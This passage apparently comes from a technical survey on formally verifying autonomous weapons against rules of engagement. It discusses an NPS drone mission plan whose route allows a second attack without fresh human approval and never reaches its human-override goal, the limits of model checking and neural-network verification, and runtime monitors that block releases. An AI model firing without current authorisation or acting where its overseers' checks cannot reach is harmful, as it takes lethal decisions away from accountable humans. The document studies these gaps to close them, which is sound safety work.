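| 35.2 Are the pirates attacking? | **Attack** | Keep watching | Return for recovery |
| 36.0 Has a new order arrived? | Fire a warning shot | Go back to 35.0, observe the pirates | Go back to tracking |
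| 41.1 After an attack, are they retreating? | Go back to tracking | Go to 41.2 | Return for recovery |
| 41.2 Are they still attacking? | Stay close | Same as success | Go to 42.0, low ammunition |

Every route from launch to the first attack goes through the success exit of goal 32.3. The plan therefore satisfies the rule that the drone never attacks before a commander has approved, as long as "success" at 32.3 means approval. The file does not guarantee this, because the goal's machine-readable instruction is a general one for radio traffic, with the note "Contact operational commander", and the requirement for approval appears only in a free-text description. If a programmer counted a delivered message as success, the drone would continue without waiting for an answer.

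The commander's approval could also be hours old when the drone attacks. The drone can repeat the loop from 35.0 to 36.0 until it judges, at 35.2, that the pirates are attacking, and two goals in that loop have a listed duration of 6,000 seconds each. No human decision comes between that judgement and the drone's attack.

#### A second attack without a second approval

After one attack, the drone can reach another like this:

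| Step | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 Attack the pirate boats | Done |
| 2 | 41.1 Are they retreating? | No |
| 3 | 41.2 to 41.5 Stay close and report | Done |
| 4 | 36.0 Has a new order arrived? | No |
| 5 | 35.0 and 35.1 Are they retreating? | No |
| 6 | 35.2 Are they attacking? | Yes |
| 7 | 40.0 and 41.0 Attack the pirate boats | Second attack |

This route avoids 32.3. A jammed radio link would presumably look the same as "no new order" at step 4, so losing contact would not stop the attacks. The designers may well have intended this, since their diagram describes lethal force as "still authorized" during the counterattack, and the drone needs a new approval to attack again if the pirates retreat. But a commander whose ROE require approval for each attack should reject the plan.

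#### Errors in the plan

The file is a research draft with several notes marked "TODO", so some errors are unsurprising, but a few would be dangerous in a real mission.

- Goal 37.0 has the title "Fire Warning Shot", but the instruction inside it is identical to the one in 41.0, which is to attack the pirate boats. A commander reads about a warning, while software that relies on the instruction would attack.
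- Goal 43.0 is there so that people monitoring the attack can interrupt it. No other goal in the file leads to it. Brutzman and McGhee's diagram includes this goal, so an officer who approved the diagram would be counting on an override that the drone never reaches.
- The exception exit of 41.2 leads to the question about ammunition, where one option is to "fight to the finish". A drone that recognised an imminent breach of its ROE at that point would take the same exit.
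- Vehicle number 102 is a lifeboat in some goals, the merchant ship in others and the recovery ship in others.

Goal 31.0, where the drone is supposed to confirm its authority and check its constraints, has no failure exit. Under a default rule printed on the diagrams, failure then leads to the same place as success, so a drone that can't confirm its authority continues to the next step. It still needs the approval at 32.3, but this is a poor default for weapons, and returning to base would be safer.

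### What the automatic checks found

The reasoner did find real mistakes in an earlier version of this plan. Each of goals 35.2 and 90.0 was listed as its own next goal, which the ontology forbids. Blais and Brutzman report that their other checks had missed both errors, which they have since corrected. The same rule would not catch the second attack, because the attack's loop passes through several goals.

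A proof that no execution breaches a constraint would show little about the pirate plan. The file states the rule on lethal force only in its descriptions and has no constraint elements, so the plan would pass the check whether or not it followed that rule.

The project also has a program that tries every sequence of outcomes. A log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows the results for six plans:

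| Plan | Paths tested | Paths with endless loops |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue of a sailor overboard | 63 | 9 |
| Tracking a lifeboat | 1,363 | 49 |
| Defence against pirates | 2,000, then stopped | 385 |
| Hospital ship: the enemy's plan | 189 | 0 |
| Hospital ship: defence without ethical control | 93 | 0 |
| Hospital ship: defence with ethical control | 93 | 0 |

In the hospital-ship scenario, an enemy plants transmitters on a friendly hospital ship so that it emits the signals of a threat. Without ethical control, a swarm of defensive robots immediately attacks the ship, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. With ethical control, the robots first try to identify the source and then ask a human to confirm the counterattack. The human refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

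The two defence plans get identical results in the log because the program looks for endless loops and doesn't test whether the robots follow any rule. The log includes the loop that leads to the second pirate attack, but the program reports it as a sign that the mission might never end, and stops following that path just before the drone would attack again.

The NPS program had to stop because it follows each path separately, even when thousands of them pass through the same goals. The pirate plan has only 49 goals, so even with a yes-or-no record of whether a current approval exists, a model checker would have at most 98 states to examine. It would finish almost at once and could check that every attack needs approval, including those after the first.

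### Problems the designers report

Early versions of the system used Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The 2022 paper says the researchers eventually rejected it for validation as "potentially undecidable", meaning that there may be no procedure guaranteed to finish with an answer for every mission. A plan with a finite number of goals and exits avoids this problem. The project still uses Prolog to step through such plans, which is a much easier task.

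The researchers wrote the ontology in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which causes a different problem because it treats anything not stated as unknown (the open-world assumption). Suppose the ontology requires every attack to have an approval step, and an analyst leaves one out. The reasoner reports no error, because it infers that the step exists but was not stated. A BDI agent with the silent-sensor error makes the opposite mistake by treating a missing report of a hospital as proof that there is none.

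OWL also allows one thing to have two names. If a plan lists two starting goals by mistake, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal unless the file states that they are different. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form, as a way to avoid both problems.

The ontology's largest gap is that it doesn't define when a breach is imminent. Developers have to describe that separately, along with the conditions for a goal's success and failure, and the robot has to recognise all of these conditions. The designers also assume the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities, so a ranking like ETHAN's would have to come from somewhere else.

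### What has run at sea

NPS has tested its robots at sea, but without ethical constraints in their mission software, according to the 2020 report. Phoenix, a 600-pound underwater vehicle, first went to sea in the mid-1990s. Its successor, Aries, weighed about 1,000 pounds and carried out longer missions. The researchers could go through all possible outcomes of Aries's missions to show that the missions were programmed correctly.

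By 2020 the researchers had run the sailor-overboard rescue as an interactive simulation, written the other scenarios as diagrams and AVCL files, and laid those out in their simulator. The report still lists field experiments as future work and recommends that the Navy set up a qualification process for robots like the one for sailors. The 2022 paper says the framework has "tested operational maturity". That is fair for the three-level design, which has been used at sea for years, but the published record of the ethical checks consists of simulations and files.

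### Plan checking and agent checking compared

| | Mission plan (NPS) | BDI agent (Liverpool) |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool examines | A graph of goals | The program that makes the decisions |
| Who can read it | An officer, with the diagram | A programmer |
| Published run time | 3 seconds for six plans, looking only for loops | About two hours for one property of VEC123 |
| What it covers | The order of goals and the exits between them | Each belief and action of the agent |
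| What it leaves out | Everything that happens inside a goal | The real world outside the environment model |

The run times measure different work, and the check of one of the six plans didn't finish. Still, a plan is much smaller than a program, which helps when ROE change. Suppose new ROE require a commander's approval for every attack on the pirates. An analyst can change a single exit so that the drone goes from 41.5 to 31.0 instead of 36.0. Every route to another attack then goes through 32.3. The tools could recheck the plan in seconds. The commander would have one changed branch to read, and would see that the drone now also repeats its warnings before each attack, which the commander may not want.

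Other changes take longer. If the new ROE protect fishing boats, editing the plan isn't enough, because someone also has to establish that the drone can recognise a fishing boat. A robot already at sea also has to receive the new plan. The 2020 report proposes digital signatures and encryption so that a robot can tell its commander's orders from an enemy's, but these don't help if no message gets through.

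Checking the plan covers much less behaviour than checking the agent's program. "Attack Pirate Boats in priority order" is a single goal, so the plan doesn't show which boat the drone chooses, how many shots it fires or whether it stops when a crew surrenders. If a commander withdraws authorisation between arming and release, that also happens within the goal, and only a check of the program would show whether the drone still fires. A developer could sensibly use AJPF once to prove that the agent always leaves a goal by the exception exit when it believes a breach is imminent, and then check the plan before each mission.

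### Public evidence on armed systems

The Ethical Control publications contain no proof that a weapon-carrying robot obeys the ROE of a real operation. Their four scenarios are unrestricted substitutes for classified ones. The Liverpool proofs concern civil aircraft and research robots, and neither Arkin's governor nor the later DARPA-funded project checks every possible run.

A navy or a manufacturer may have such a proof and keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the ROE. Researchers could still do more in public than they have, by adding a dozen of the Sanremo rules to the pirate plan as real constraints, checking every route, and publishing the plan with the results.

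## What the proof leaves open about perception

A model checker can prove that an agent never fires unless it believes its target is military. Whether the target *is* military is a separate question, which the check doesn't address. For the invented weapons clause, the two statements differ by one letter:

```
Proved by the model checker:   □(A release(o1) → B hostile_military(o1))
Required by distinction:       □(A release(o1) →   hostile_military(o1))
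```

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* makes this substitution deliberately. Its method checks that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (□B ¬bad), rather than that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). The paper also explains □B ¬bad as meaning that the agent "never believes that something bad happens", which is a weaker condition and allows the silent-sensor error.

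*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) compares two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit, and the other speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. Model checking can rule out deliberate speeding but not the false belief. Similarly, a weapon with a false belief can kill civilians while satisfying every formula in its specification.

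### What the aircraft study assumes

Most of the assumptions that Webster and colleagues list in their 2014 study of VEC123 have a military counterpart that is harder to defend.

| Part of the system | Assumption in the aircraft study | Counterpart for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Detect-and-avoid sensor | It detects every intruder and notifies the agent | The classifier recognises every protected person and object |
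| Fuel sensor | It never reports an old level as the current one | The target database is up to date |
| Environment reports | They contain no false notices of closed airspace | No intelligence report is mistaken or planted |
| Air traffic control link | It passes on new instructions whenever the agent polls it | A withdrawal of authorisation always gets through |
| Route planner | It never returns an invalid route | The aim point is on the chosen target |
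| Flight control system | It carries out the agent's orders and does nothing else | The weapon goes where the agent sends it, and nothing else can fire it |
| Formulas | Someone has translated the requirements correctly | The same, for ROE that change |

During the checks, the sensors had access to the simulator's record of the truth, so they could not be wrong. Webster and colleagues mention that model checking can also handle inaccurate sensors, but leave this out of the study.

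To reach a conclusion about the world, a verifier has to add such assumptions to the proof. *Practical Verification* does this for its rescue robot. The model checker showed that the robot either believes it has seen a human or eventually believes it has visited every square. The paper then adds three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human if and only if one is in its square, it is always in the square where it believes it is, and the human doesn't move. An automatic theorem prover derived from these that the robot actually finds the human on a three-by-three grid. If the human can move, the proof fails because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time.

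The assumption about the robot's sensors works in both directions. To rule out wrongful attacks, a weapon needs only one of them:

```
□(B hostile_military(o1) → hostile_military(o1))
```

If every object the agent believes to be hostile is hostile, the proved formula gives the rule that distinction requires. The converse, that the agent recognises every hostile object, affects how useful the weapon is but not whether it attacks the wrong things. For protected sites, however, the agent must recognise every one, because `clear(o1)` is true only if there are none. No real classifier satisfies even the first condition every time. Luckcuck points out that AI techniques for recognising objects are often inherently statistical, so the most anyone can establish is how often the belief is wrong.

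### From a proof to an error bound

The proof is still useful when perception is imperfect, because it limits how often the weapon can go wrong. Let *p* be the statement that the object is a hostile military one, and suppose a model checker has proved that the agent releases a weapon only if it believes *p*. Whenever the agent releases a weapon at an object for which *p* is false, it must also hold a false belief in *p*. Wrongful releases therefore cannot be more common than false beliefs:

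```
P(release | p is false)  ≤  P(agent believes p | p is false)
```

Without the proof, the left-hand side could be larger, since a programming error might release a weapon when the agent doesn't believe *p*. Engineers would have to test the whole weapon for such errors. If the assumptions about the controls hold, the proof lets them concentrate on measuring how often perception produces a false belief.

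The same reasoning works for all three beliefs in the weapons clause. The error rates here are invented:

| Belief | How often the agent holds it wrongly |
|---|---|
| `hostile_military(o1)` | In 2% of encounters where the object is not a hostile military one |
| `authorised(o1)` | In 0.1% of encounters without current authorisation |
| `clear(o1)` | In 5% of encounters with a protected site nearby |

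A release breaks the clause if at least one of the conditions is false at that moment. Because the agent must believe all three hold before it releases a weapon, at least one of its beliefs is then wrong. The chance of such an error is at most the sum of the rates, 2% + 0.1% + 5% = 7.1%. So in encounters where the clause forbids a release, the agent releases a weapon at most 7.1% of the time. Most of this bound comes from the search for protected sites. Halving the error rate for authorisation would lower the bound only to 7.05%, while halving the rate for protected sites would lower it to 4.6%.

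Adding the rates is safe however the errors are related, but multiplying them is correct only if the errors are independent. If an object is civilian and also stands beside a hospital, the agent must be wrong about both facts before it fires. Multiplying the rates puts the chance of this at 2% × 5%, or one in 1,000. But if both beliefs come from the same old map, the agent may well be wrong about both, and the chance could be as high as 2%.

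The rates must also be per encounter, not per image. Suppose a classifier mislabels a civilian truck as hostile in 2% of images, and the agent looks at ten images and fires if the classifier labels any of them hostile. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The programmer can require several hostile labels before the agent fires, but the classifier may make the same mistake on all ten images if they show the truck from the same angle.

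#### The same error rate in different places

The number of wrongful releases also depends on what the weapon encounters. The following table applies the 7.1% bound to 1,000 encounters and assumes that the agent attacks 90% of lawful targets.

| Encounters where the clause forbids release | Wrongful releases, at most | Lawful releases | Wrongful share of all releases, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 810 | 1% |
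| 500 | 36 | 450 | 7% |
| 900 | 64 | 90 | 42% |
| 990 | 70 | 9 | 89% |

The software, the sensors and the proof are the same in every row. A weapon that performs acceptably against an armoured column in a desert could, over a city, aim most of its attacks at things it should not attack. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the real numbers may be much lower, but a commander can't tell from the proof by how much. Anyone who quotes an error rate for such a weapon should also say how many of the objects in the area are likely to be civilian.

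### How many trials the bound needs

Someone has to show that the error rates are as low as the developer claims. If the true rate is *e*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires enough trials to bring that chance below 5%, which is roughly 3/*e* trials when *e* is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
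|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% (one in 1,000) | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the third figure from 2,995 to about 4,700. The condition must also be false in every trial, so testing for false beliefs about protected sites requires 59 encounters with a hospital or mosque nearby. Establishing each of the three invented rates at 95% confidence gives only about 85% confidence in the total of 7.1%, because any of the three results might be a fluke.

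Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets the safety standards of civil aviation. In their 2011 report, Webster and colleagues cite a requirement that a single fault capable of causing a catastrophe occur at most once in a billion flying hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a fault to show that it meets this requirement.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. If they don't, the error rate in use can be higher. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network for recognising German road signs. It correctly identified just over 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the types of sign that Germany lacks.

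Battlefield data are usually not very representative of the conditions a classifier will face. Recordings from the last war show different vehicles, terrain and clothing. Three thousand frames from one flight are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Civilians behave differently once bombing starts, and may flee in convoys that look like military ones. The enemy also tries to cause errors, as in the Navy's scenario of the hospital ship with planted transmitters, and will use whatever disguise works most often. Retraining the classifier halfway through a campaign makes the earlier trials much weaker evidence, because they tested different software.

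Authorisation is an exception because an engineer can send, withdraw, delay and jam thousands of messages in a laboratory, and the results should carry over fairly well to the real radio. The error rate for the belief about authorisation is probably much lower than for the other two.

### An unreliable sensor in PRISM

The 2011 study by Webster and colleagues is an early attempt to include sensor error in the check itself. It uses PRISM, the model checker that calculates probabilities, on a simple model of a civil unmanned aircraft. With a perfect sensor, the aircraft followed the head-on rule with probability 1. Webster and colleagues then gave it a sensor with "95% accuracy". Each time an object approached, the aircraft switched to emergency avoidance with probability 0.95 and flew on as normal with probability 0.05. They asked PRISM for the chance that the aircraft obeys the rule throughout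 a run:

```
P=? [ G (objectIsApproaching → state = EmergencyAvoid) ]
```

Here `G` means the same as □. The answer was 0.867, so an aircraft whose sensor works 95% of the time follows the rule on only about 87% of runs. This is probably because a run can include several approaches, and missing any one of them breaks an "always" rule. Three approaches at 95% each would give 0.857.

The calculation took milliseconds, so it is easy to repeat with different error rates. But the 95% was assumed, not measured, and the result can't be more reliable than that number. The model also covers only missed detections. Webster and colleagues left out false alarms as less of a problem for this rule, since an unnecessary right turn is usually harmless. A model of a weapon needs to include both kinds of error, because a false alarm about a tank can kill people just as a missed hospital can.

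### Distances in the environment model

In VEC123's usual environment model, an approaching aircraft is represented only by a sensor alert. For the stricter version of the 500-foot rule, Webster and colleagues built the second model, which includes positions and speeds. In it, both aircraft stay at constant altitude, and the approaching aircraft never changes course. They also reduced the agent to the plans it needs to avoid other aircraft.

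In the first check, the sensor detected the intruder at 20,000 feet, and there was only one run to examine. AJPF then checked sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, for a total of 1,001 cases. The agent never believed the separation was unsafe in any of them.

Webster and colleagues also compared the model with their flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet:

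| | Closest distance between the aircraft | Difference from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | |
| First model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Revised model, turning at 0.83° per second | 929 feet | 109 feet |

They repeated the check with the revised model, and the rule still held at every range, but both models were too optimistic. The simulated aircraft cleared the 500-foot limit by 320 feet, so the first model's error of 309 feet was almost as large as the margin. In a closer encounter, AJPF could have proved that the aircraft keeps its distance when the simulated one did not. A verifier should therefore check for a margin larger than the model's known error. Here that would mean checking for at least 609 feet instead of 500, and even this figure depends on the simulator being right.

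This check limits the sensor's range but assumes it makes no errors, since the belief `separationUnsafe` always matches the true distance. A model of a weapon could also let the reported position of a hospital differ from the true one by up to, say, 50 metres, and check the true distance with the P operator.

A more detailed model can also make a check less thorough. The simple model covers both possibilities, alert and no alert, at every moment. In a detailed model where no intruder approaches head-on, the sensor never raises the alert, so the checker never examines the agent's response to it. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail, and varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading as well as the sensor range.

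### Joining the agent's proof to the controls

Other mathematical methods can support the assumption that the aircraft carries out its orders. Engineers can model a whole system as a hybrid automaton, which combines a set of discrete states with equations for how quantities such as position and speed change within each state. According to *Practical Verification*, tools for checking such models work poorly with complicated decisions, and many accept only simple equations. It therefore recommends analysing the controls separately and using logic to combine the results.

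Webster and colleagues mention a proof by Platzer and Clarke that two aircraft flying a particular roundabout manoeuvre never collide. An agent that used this manoeuvre could have a safety argument like the following:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If there is an intruder, the agent believes so in time | Sensor trials |
| If the agent believes there is an intruder, it orders the manoeuvre | Model checking of the agent |
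| If both aircraft fly the manoeuvre, they do not collide | Platzer and Clarke's proof |

This example is hypothetical, as VEC123 simply turns right. It also assumes that the other pilot joins in. Setting the argument out like this lets a reviewer see which steps have mathematical proofs and which rest on trials.

The step that turns measurements into beliefs should get the same treatment. The Liverpool group's satellite software uses a separate component, the abstraction engine, to turn readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "a thruster is broken". The engine is written in a version of Gwendolen, so the thresholds are in code that a person can read. For a weapon, the equivalent threshold is the score at which "probably a tank" becomes `hostile_military(o1)`. A commander and a lawyer should approve that number, because it determines how much doubt can remain when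 the agent treats an object as a target.

Proofs about the controls could also show that a missile lands within a given distance of its aim point. This would help verify compliance with the rule on protected sites, provided the locations of those sites are known.

### Verifying the neural network

The component that recognises objects is usually a neural network, and researchers have been developing tools to verify such networks too. The tools treat the network as a mathematical function. Given a set of possible inputs and a condition on the output, they search for either a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set or an input that violates it.

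Progress is easiest to follow in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 report lists 13 tools. These are some of the tasks from 2026, all of them civil or academic:

| Network | Size | What the tool has to prove |
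|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Rules about its advice, over ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| MetaRoom, for recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
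| A cut-down version of the object detector YOLO | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the same object after small changes to the image |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same after small changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The tools can run out of time on any of these tasks. The largest network has 138 million parameters, a substantial size for a classifier, but the set of changes tested on it sometimes covers only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

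Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small photographs into ten everyday categories. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66% of the test images a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value would alter the correct answer. For a network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. The tool that won the 2026 competition ran 60,000 checks across six networks and failed to finish 2,994 of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

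There are also doubts about exactly what the tools verify, because many assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that examine the network's actual code, including the rounding. Their success rate fell to single digits on whole networks. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition includes tasks with known answers, and it awards 10 points for a right result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Second place in 2026 went to a tool that its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. A weapons reviewer would want evidence that the tool is sound.

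#### A stable label can be wrong

Most of the image tasks check local robustness, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls the most widely studied property. Take a sample image x₀ whose correct class is c. The network is robust at x₀ if it gives the same class to every image within a small distance ε:

```
for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,  the network assigns class c
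```

The definition of robustness starts from an image that somebody has already labelled correctly, but the image a weapon takes of a stranger has no such label. A tool can still show that the network would give the same answer for almost identical images. If the network has mistaken a farmer for a fighter, though, this shows only that it would repeat the mistake on those images. A network that labels everybody a combatant is robust at every image of a combatant, for changes of any size, and mislabels every civilian.

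The proof also doesn't cover the kind of change that alters a person's legal status. When someone drops a rifle and raises both hands, many colour values change by far more than the 1/255 the proof allows. Legal status can differ even between the people in two identical photographs, if one is a farmer carrying a rifle to protect livestock and the other is a fighter on the way to an ambush.

Proving that an agent identifies civilians correctly would require a formula that defines "civilian" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the general point that formal methods require an exact definition of correctness, and adds, about writing such a definition, that "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

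Verification works better when the correct answer is a physical quantity. ACAS Xu takes measurements instead of images, so engineers can state rules for its advice directly. One image task in the competition comes closer to perception, using a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle. The task's designers trained a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other inputs controlling the surroundings. The verification tool must prove that, for small ranges of those five inputs, the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one. This ties the output to a fact about the scene instead of to a sample image. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and someone has to show that these resemble real camera images. A similar approach might work for the distance from a target to a known building, but not for whether the people inside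 are civilians.

Robustness is still useful because it removes one way for sensor noise or an enemy's tampering to change a label. Developers should report it as limited protection against such changes and measure the rate of false identification separately.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Калинин (2026) in *Провал разведки и технологий*, put the number of children killed at 123 or more and found that the Pentagon had relied on outdated data, satellite images and Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Maven helps people choose targets and is not an autonomous weapon, so this case concerns the information behind an attack, not the kind of agent that AJPF can check.

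The causes remain contested. The US military opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, but it had published no results by July (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) or by 26 November (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September). Some coverage goes further than the evidence. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) blames AI, but the text lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts, all from Bloomberg's account of an unreleased review.

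If the press reports are right about the outdated intelligence, a verified agent could have made the same mistake. Suppose its database listed the building as military and showed no school nearby. The agent would believe `hostile_military(o1)` and `clear(o1)`, both from that database, and would fire if authorised. The weapons clause would hold in that run, and so would the version with the P operator if the verifier's environment model took its facts from the same database.

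A developer can add a rule against old information:

```
□(A release(o1) → B recent_image(o1))
```

A model checker could prove that the agent never attacks without a recent image of the target, once a commander has decided how many days count as recent. The proof would not show that a person or classifier had interpreted the image correctly.

The error rates in the bound must therefore cover the whole route from the original intelligence to the agent's belief, not just the final classifier. If testers give the weapon a correct and current target list before each trial, they will not learn how it performs with an outdated one.

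## Checking the rules while the system runs

A model checker's proof no longer applies if something happens that the environment model excludes. The checker must also be able to explore the program, which rules out large language models.

Armed forces have begun to try language models in staff work. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, mention Thunderforge, a US programme that uses language-model agents for campaign planning and wargaming. A language model reads free text instead of a few dozen on-off inputs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-word messages. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that these models behave somewhat randomly, that nobody can inspect their reasoning, and that developers keep updating them. Ferrando considers verifying them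 formally before deployment impractical and recommends monitoring what they do.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a stream of events from the running system against a rule written as a formula. Luckcuck distinguishes online monitors, which work during operation, from offline ones, which read the logs afterwards. An online monitor can record a violation, alert a person or block the action.

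### A rule about the past, checked event by event

Monitors work best with rules about what has already happened. Take this invented rule:

> The system may release a weapon at an object only if a commander authorised an attack on that object within the last ten minutes and has not withdrawn the authorisation since.

For the object `o1`, the formula is:

```
□(release(o1) → (¬withdraw(o1) S≤10 authorise(o1)))
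```

The operator S ("since") is the past-time counterpart of "until" in LTL. Here, `p S≤10 q` means that q happened in the last ten minutes and p has held ever since. The monitor can check this without keeping the whole history. For each object, it stores only the time of the latest authorisation still in force, and deletes that time when a withdrawal arrives.

| Time | Event | Stored afterwards | Verdict |
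|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | `authorise(o1)` | o1: 12:00 | |
| 12:03 | `authorise(o2)` | o1: 12:00, o2: 12:03 | |
| 12:04 | `release(o1)` | No change | Complies, authorisation 4 minutes old |
| 12:06 | `withdraw(o2)` | o1: 12:00 | |
| 12:07 | `release(o2)` | No change | **Violation**, authorisation withdrawn |
| 12:09 | `release(o1)` | No change | Complies, authorisation 9 minutes old |
| 12:12 | `release(o1)` | No change | **Violation**, authorisation 12 minutes old |

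The event `release(o1)` occurs three times, and only the history shows that the last one is unlawful. Arkin's governor has no operators for time, so it would need another component to check whether the authorisation was still valid.

The trace also shows a weakness in the rule. The release at 12:09 is a second attack under the same approval, as in the Navy's pirate plan. A commander who wants a new approval for each attack would have to change the rule so that the monitor deletes the stored time after every release.

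Rules about the future are harder to monitor. If a rule says only that the agent must eventually stop after a cease-fire order, the monitor can never report a violation, because the agent might still stop later. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that the correct verdict in such cases is "inconclusive", which some monitoring logics include as a third truth value. The usual solution is to add a deadline. If the rule requires the agent to stop within five seconds, the monitor can report a violation if the agent has not stopped by then. Several monitoring languages can express such deadlines, but AJPF's property language cannot.

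Support for time limits can affect which violations a monitoring tool catches. Kekatos and colleagues ran two existing tools on 18 short evacuation missions in which their own monitor had found six violations of the rules about order and timing. The one that supports time limits found the same six. The other, whose basic language has no time limits, found five and missed a launch that had all its clearances but came too late for an urgent casualty.

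### What a monitor can guarantee

*RV4JaCa* (2022), which presents a monitoring tool for programs with several agents, describes runtime verification as more lightweight than model checking because it checks only how the system behaves while it runs. For the same reason, runtime verification gives a weaker guarantee.

| | Model checking | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every run of the program in the environment model | The run now taking place |
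| What it needs | A program that a checker can explore | Events that the monitor can observe |
| When a fault comes to light | Before deployment | When the violation happens, or just before |
| What a clean result means | No run in the model breaks the rule | The system has not broken the rule so far |
| Typical way to be misled | A wrong model | Missing or false events |

A monitor that only raises alarms guarantees very little, since it may report an unlawful attack after the weapon has been released. The guarantee is much stronger if the monitor sits between the planner and the weapon and blocks every release that breaks the rule. No run can then contain such a release, whatever the planner decides. This guarantee requires no proof about the planner, but it does depend on the monitor being correct. Luckcuck points out that monitors are usually simpler than the systems they watch, which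 makes them easier to analyse.

Blocking works only for prohibitions, though. A monitor can stop an agent from firing without a recent image of the target, but it can't make the agent take one. Blocking an action can itself be dangerous, as in the brake-failure case.

A monitor can also miss faults that model checking finds. For example, a monitor for VEC123's rule about deleting fuel readings would have stayed inconclusive throughout the flight because the rule has no deadline.

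Nor does a monitor show that the agent's beliefs are true, so the earlier bound on wrongful releases from perception errors still applies.

### When an assumption behind a proof fails

Monitors can also check the assumptions behind an earlier proof. The basic reason to do this, according to *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), is that nobody can confirm assumptions about the environment until the environment is fixed. Developers can prove that the software behaves correctly if the assumptions hold, then monitor those assumptions while the system runs.

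Ferrando and colleagues did this for two civil systems whose agents they had checked with AJPF. The developer writes the assumptions once, in a small language made for the purpose. Software then generates both the environment model for AJPF and the monitor from this description, so the monitor should check the same assumptions that the proof relied on.

One of the systems is the cruise control described earlier. With no assumptions about the driver, AJPF needed 7,378 states and about 12 minutes to check one property, roughly that the car always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. Adding two assumptions, one of which was that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, reduced this to 2,947 states and four and a half minutes.

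The researchers then changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The property no longer held for every driver, since one who kept accelerating in a dangerous situation would prevent the car from ever braking. But it still held under the assumption about the driver, so the proof succeeded. In a motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver accelerated unsafely, and took about half a millisecond per event on average.

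The other system was a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with them it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that the rover's mast always opens on command. When the researchers made the mast fail, the monitor raised the alarm only at the rover's next command, which was to turn its wheels. The assumption set no deadline for the mast to open, so the monitor would not have raised an alarm if the rover had waited.

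In both cases the monitor only reported the problem. An earlier short paper, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), suggests handing control to a human or a failsafe system when the monitor detects a broken assumption in operation. If this happens during testing, the developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. The 2021 paper adds that a broken assumption doesn't always mean danger, but leaves open how to tell the harmless cases from the serious ones. A weapon that hasn't fired can hold fire at every such alarm, which would prevent some lawful attacks, but this isn't possible for a missile already in flight.

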